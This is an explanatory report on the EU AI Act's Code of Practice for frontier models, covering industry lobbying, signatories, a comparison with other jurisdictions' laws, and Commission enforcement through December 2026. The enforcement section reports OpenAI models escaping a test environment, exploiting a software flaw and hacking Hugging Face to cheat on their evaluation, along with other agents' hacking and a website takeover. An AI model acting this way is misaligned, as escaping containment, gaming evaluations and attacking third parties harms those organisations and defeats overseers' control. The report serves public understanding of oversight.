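On 30 June 2025, 33 European startup founders and investors complained that the Code was incomplete. On 3 July, 46 chief executives asked for a two-year pause of the Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's competitiveness. Their companies included Airbus, BNP Paribas and Mistral, according to the Financial Times' *EU pushes ahead with AI code of practice*.

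The Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and more than 40 academics and organisations had warned the Commission on 25 June not to give in to industry pressure, as CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* reported.

Laura Caroli, who had worked on the Act in the European Parliament, and Risto Uuk of FLI gave the chief executives the most detailed reply in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025). They pointed out that the duties were in the Act and that companies had known the starting date for a year. Only a handful of companies faced the strictest rules, and many of those had already published safety frameworks. Even the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched the industry's best practices. They argued that a delay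 would therefore punish the companies that had prepared.

The startups' complaint about timing was reasonable, since companies got the final text only 23 days before the duties applied. But the Commission couldn't fine anyone for another year, and Caroli and Uuk expected it to give signatories time to adjust. Their argument about existing practice is strong for companies like OpenAI and Google, but weaker for a newcomer that crosses the compute threshold without a safety team. The Code lets smaller companies write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation, but doesn't exempt them from the evaluations. The Commission published the Code without granting a pause.

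### How safety researchers judged the final text

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, was enthusiastic about the Code. Its founder, Campos, said in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025) that the Code had largely improved on SaferAI's own framework. His colleague Henry Papadatos called the Code "a massive step in the right direction" in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

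Papadatos thought the Code went well beyond what companies were doing. No company's framework fully covered all four mandatory risks. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, for example, and Meta's left out loss of control. Companies usually measured what a model could do but not how likely it was to cause harm. This partly conflicts with the claim that the rules matched existing practice. Most leading companies probably had the main elements, such as a framework and tests for dangerous capabilities, but none had everything in the Code.

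Papadatos also criticised the freedom companies have to define acceptable risk. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so that is

10^9 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 114,155 years

of non-stop flying by a single aircraft. Nobody can yet calculate AI risks that precisely, as Papadatos accepted, but he wanted future rules to move towards explicit limits. He was also concerned about models that companies use only for their own AI research. These fall outside the Code, although a company could lose control of a model before ever releasing it.

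FLI and The Future Society were more worried about what lobbying had done to the text. Hours before publication, Caroli and Uuk wrote that the Code had already been "substantially weakened" from earlier versions, but they still wanted it to take effect on time. Two members of the European Parliament, Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, welcomed the compromise as a "first level of protection" but were worried about its implementation, according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*.

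The drafters, including Anderljung, worried most about the regulator. They asked for a review of the chapter about every two years and for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. They also wanted the Commission to update the compute threshold, because hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years and most would no longer be at the frontier.

### Who signed

The Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025 (Euronews, 2025). Its September 2026 list had 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, and still included the large ones, such as Amazon and OpenAI. Mistral signed even though it had asked for a pause. Google signed while warning that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. In July 2026, just before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety work followed the Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*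 (Daws, 2026).

xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter, accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", according to TechInformed.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code. It announced this in February 2025, five months before the final text existed, and later said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". No Chinese company was among the first signatories, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the list in September 2026.

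## Is the EU the main binding regulator of frontier AI?

Brussels became "the world's top AI regulator" on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). This is about right in terms of legal powers, because no other government has such strong powers over so many of the leading developers. But the EU isn't alone in having binding rules, and by early December the Commission had used only its mildest power, requesting information.

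### Who else has binding rules?

The EU's duties are law, but so are those of California, New York, South Korea and China.

| Jurisdiction | Main duties | Threshold | Regulator's powers | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Demand information, evaluate models, restrict or recall them | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |
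| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | 10^26 FLOP; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation | Took effect January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | Similar to California's | Attorney General can sue; a new state office oversees developers | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Due to take effect January 2027 |
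| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Assess and reduce risks over a model's life | 10^26 FLOP, plus other criteria | Investigate and order corrections | 30 million won (under €20,000) | Took effect January 2026, with a grace period for fines |
| China, generative AI measures of 2023 | Security assessment and registration for many public services | None based on compute | Order corrections, suspend a service | Set by other laws | Took effect August 2023 |
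| US federal government | No general safety duties for frontier models | None | Existing laws, such as consumer protection | Depends on the law | Executive order of December 2025 directs challenges to state AI laws |

The EU's threshold is a tenth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold used by California and South Korea. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's threshold but well below the higher one. A model trained on the same data would need about 1.07 trillion parameters to reach 10^26 FLOP.

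The penalties differ even more. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million. SB 53 also gives the state no power to inspect a model or take it off the market.

California's law, however, is clearer than the EU's about models that developers use only internally. It requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from these models and to send summaries of their assessments to the state.

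China, unlike the EU, usually requires a company to pass a security assessment and register before it offers a chatbot to the public. This is closer to the pre-release approval that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted from the EU. But the assessments are largely about political content and other harmful output, and the leading American developers don't offer their chatbots in mainland China.

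The American state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but Congress can override them and courts can strike them down. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that US lawmakers were proposing a "kill switch" in July 2026 that would let developers shut down a model in an emergency. If the state laws fell and nothing replaced them, binding safety rules for American developers would come even more from the EU.

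### How far does the EU's influence reach?

The Act binds leading American and Chinese developers that offer their models in the EU, whether or not they signed the Code of Practice.

Compute still leaves gaps. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the usual estimate is

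6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

a third of the EU's threshold. The Commission would have to designate such a model individually to put it in the upper tier. It would also find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in Europe, and it can't recall copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

The strongest case for EU influence beyond its borders came from GovAI before the Act was law. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung distinguished a "de facto" Brussels effect, in which companies change their products worldwide because of EU law, from a "de jure" effect, in which other governments copy the law. They tentatively concluded that both were likely for parts of the AI Act.

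Their argument for the de facto effect is that a company will follow EU rules everywhere if the European market is too valuable to leave and a separate European version would cost more than a single compliant one. They thought this especially likely for large US technology companies with high-risk AI systems.

The argument works well for some of the duties on frontier models. Once a developer has tested for the EU whether a model could help with biological weapons, it has done the work for every other country too. The developer also can't limit its protection of the model's weights against theft to Europe. The argument works less well for release decisions, because a company can launch a model elsewhere first. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU an upcoming model that handled images as well as text, although that dispute was mainly about data protection law.

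Suppose a company earns €10 billion a year, €2 billion of it in the EU. Leaving the EU market would cost it €2 billion a year, far more than the maximum fine of €300 million. Delaying a new model there by three months would put at most €500 million of sales at risk, and probably much less, since customers could keep using its existing models. Developers are therefore more likely to delay a model than to leave the EU market.

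The evidence for the de jure effect is weaker. California's rules on safety frameworks and incident reports resemble the EU's, but leading companies had already published voluntary frameworks, and lawmakers in both places could draw on those.

US opposition also limits what the EU can do. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another EU law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, acknowledged US resistance to international rules but promised to keep enforcing the Act. The same newsletter summarised a New York Times investigation that found Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not yet decided whether to tighten regulation, because they feared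 the economic and geopolitical consequences if other countries didn't follow.

### What has the Commission done since August 2026?

The Commission faced an urgent case before it had the power to act. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did it to cheat on their own evaluation. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to a report carried by Euronext, Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public.

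Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55, he wrote. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The drafters of the Code had expected only 5 to 15 companies to provide models with systemic risk, so many of the recipients probably have only the lighter duties.

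Virkkunen explained that the Commission didn't ask every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). In October she told the Act's scientific panel that the questions covered security, including whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of, as well as outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

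In September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report after OpenAI agents took over a German website. "We have seen many losses of control recently," its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, according to AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026).

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that by 9 October the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the hacking incidents. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission pressed both companies for more detail in November. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

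No evaluation, corrective order or fine had followed by 6 December. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, even though the United States has no law on frontier models. It confirmed the investigation on 30 September. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on safety incidents, according to reports collected by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

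### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

The two companies' best defence may be that the Act didn't apply. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Bot Mutiny reported that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during development as putting an agent into service.

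A Commission official replied, in the same report, that the AI Office would not enforce the Act in the testing phase. But the official said "the AI Act becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compared such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison makes sense as policy but has little basis in the text of the Act. A company places a model on the market when it supplies the model to others, so losing control of it doesn't count. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from its exemption, but the Act defines this as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these models to attack real companies.

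The Commission has a better argument if the company later releases the model. Article 55's duties cover systemic risks that stem from a model's development, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything from the start of the main training run onwards as part of the same model's lifecycle. Companies that signed the Code, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also promised to manage risks during development, before release.

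None of this can override Article 2(8), but the exemption could be read more narrowly than Scannell reads it. The Commission may not be able to regulate a test in progress. Once the model is on sale, though, the Commission could treat an escape during testing as evidence that the provider's risk assessment or security was inadequate. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources described a similar argument.

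That leaves two kinds of model:

- A model that the company later releases in the EU: the Commission can probably ask what went wrong during development and require the company to fix it.
- A model that never leaves the laboratory: the exemption probably applies, unless the company uses the model internally in a way that counts as placing it on the market.

The second kind is the more serious problem for safety researchers, because a company might keep its most dangerous model to itself. Whether a model is exempt also depends on the facts of the case. If one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was already on the EU market, the exemption for testing before release would not cover it.

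The Hugging Face breach happened in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission couldn't yet impose fines. OpenAI could also argue, then, that a fine for the breach would be retroactive. That argument would not cover failures that continued after 2 August, when the Commission's power to fine began.

### Can about 40 people supervise the frontier?

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Code's drafters had asked for 100 people in the safety unit. If only 5 to 15 companies are in the upper tier, the safety team has between 2.5 and 7.6 people per company. The team must also watch for unreported dangerous models and prepare evaluations that could require specialists in biology and cybersecurity.

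McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the AI Office was adding 38 people, but Soares described this as a proposal that depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all 38 joined the safety team, it would have 76 people, 24 fewer than the drafters wanted.

The AI Office can also hire outside evaluators and consult the scientific panel, whose 60 members include many AI safety researchers. The European Commission lists Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Matthias Samwald among them, all of whom helped draft the Code. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, has spent much of his career studying existential risk at the University of Cambridge. Its vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has been executive director of The Future Society. Members serve in a personal capacity and must declare their interests.

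The panel can influence enforcement. A simple majority of its members can send the Commission an alert about a model, and one third can authorise a proposal for a request for information, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them and the possibility that AI will improve itself. Its experts warned that leading companies were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported, Bot Mutiny wrote.

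Access to models may be as big a problem as staff. Before its powers began, the Commission struggled to get access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. According to IAPP, Regnier said the Commission would "ensure" access, if needed, once the powers started in August. Testers without such powers depend on developers' goodwill. Martino Lena noted in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute no access to a later version, Mythos 5.1, before its release. The Commission can now insist on access, but it had not opened an evaluation by early December.

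### What do safety researchers want the Commission to do?

In July 2026, before enforcement began, researchers and civil society organisations wrote to von der Leyen and Virkkunen, asking them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". The letter argued that the rules would lose credibility without penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Touzet wanted the AI Office to concentrate its small staff on the few companies with the most capable models, and to look at biological risks and loss of control without waiting for a disaster.

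In November, The Future Society, the French AI safety centre CeSIA and the think tank Pour Demain wrote a second letter, this time to the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet. Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament joined them. According to Uuk, they wanted the Commission to follow up its requests with the full range of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

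They also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies tell it. The most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and a regulator that can't measure training compute or repeat an evaluation has to take much of what they say on trust. Martino Lena adds that evaluation results depend on companies' judgement. OpenAI, for example, counted refusals as successes when it tested what its GPT-6 Astra model could do, assuming that a model that refuses might still be capable of the task. That is cautious, but if another company chose differently, their results would not be comparable. Lena wants the AI Office to publish a standard list of such decisions and make companies explain each one.

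The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has concentrated on procedure. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, published in November, concerns the AI Office's supervision of AI systems, not of general-purpose models. FLI broadly supported the draft's time limits for bringing cases and its safeguards for access to the file, but wanted better protection for people who give the Commission information. Such protection would matter just as much for frontier models, because employees may be the first to know about a dangerous test result.

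The Commission told critics in October that the Act was strong enough because companies face large fines or even bans, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). But Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's own political camp, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, Uuk reported in October.

Four months without a formal case is not slow by the Commission's standards. It opened proceedings against X under the EU's law on online platforms in December 2023 and issued its first fine two years later. But AI companies replace their leading models within months, so a two-year case would probably end long after the model had been retired. This makes the researchers' demand for early evaluations more urgent than their demand for fines, because an evaluation can find a dangerous fault while people are still using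 the model.
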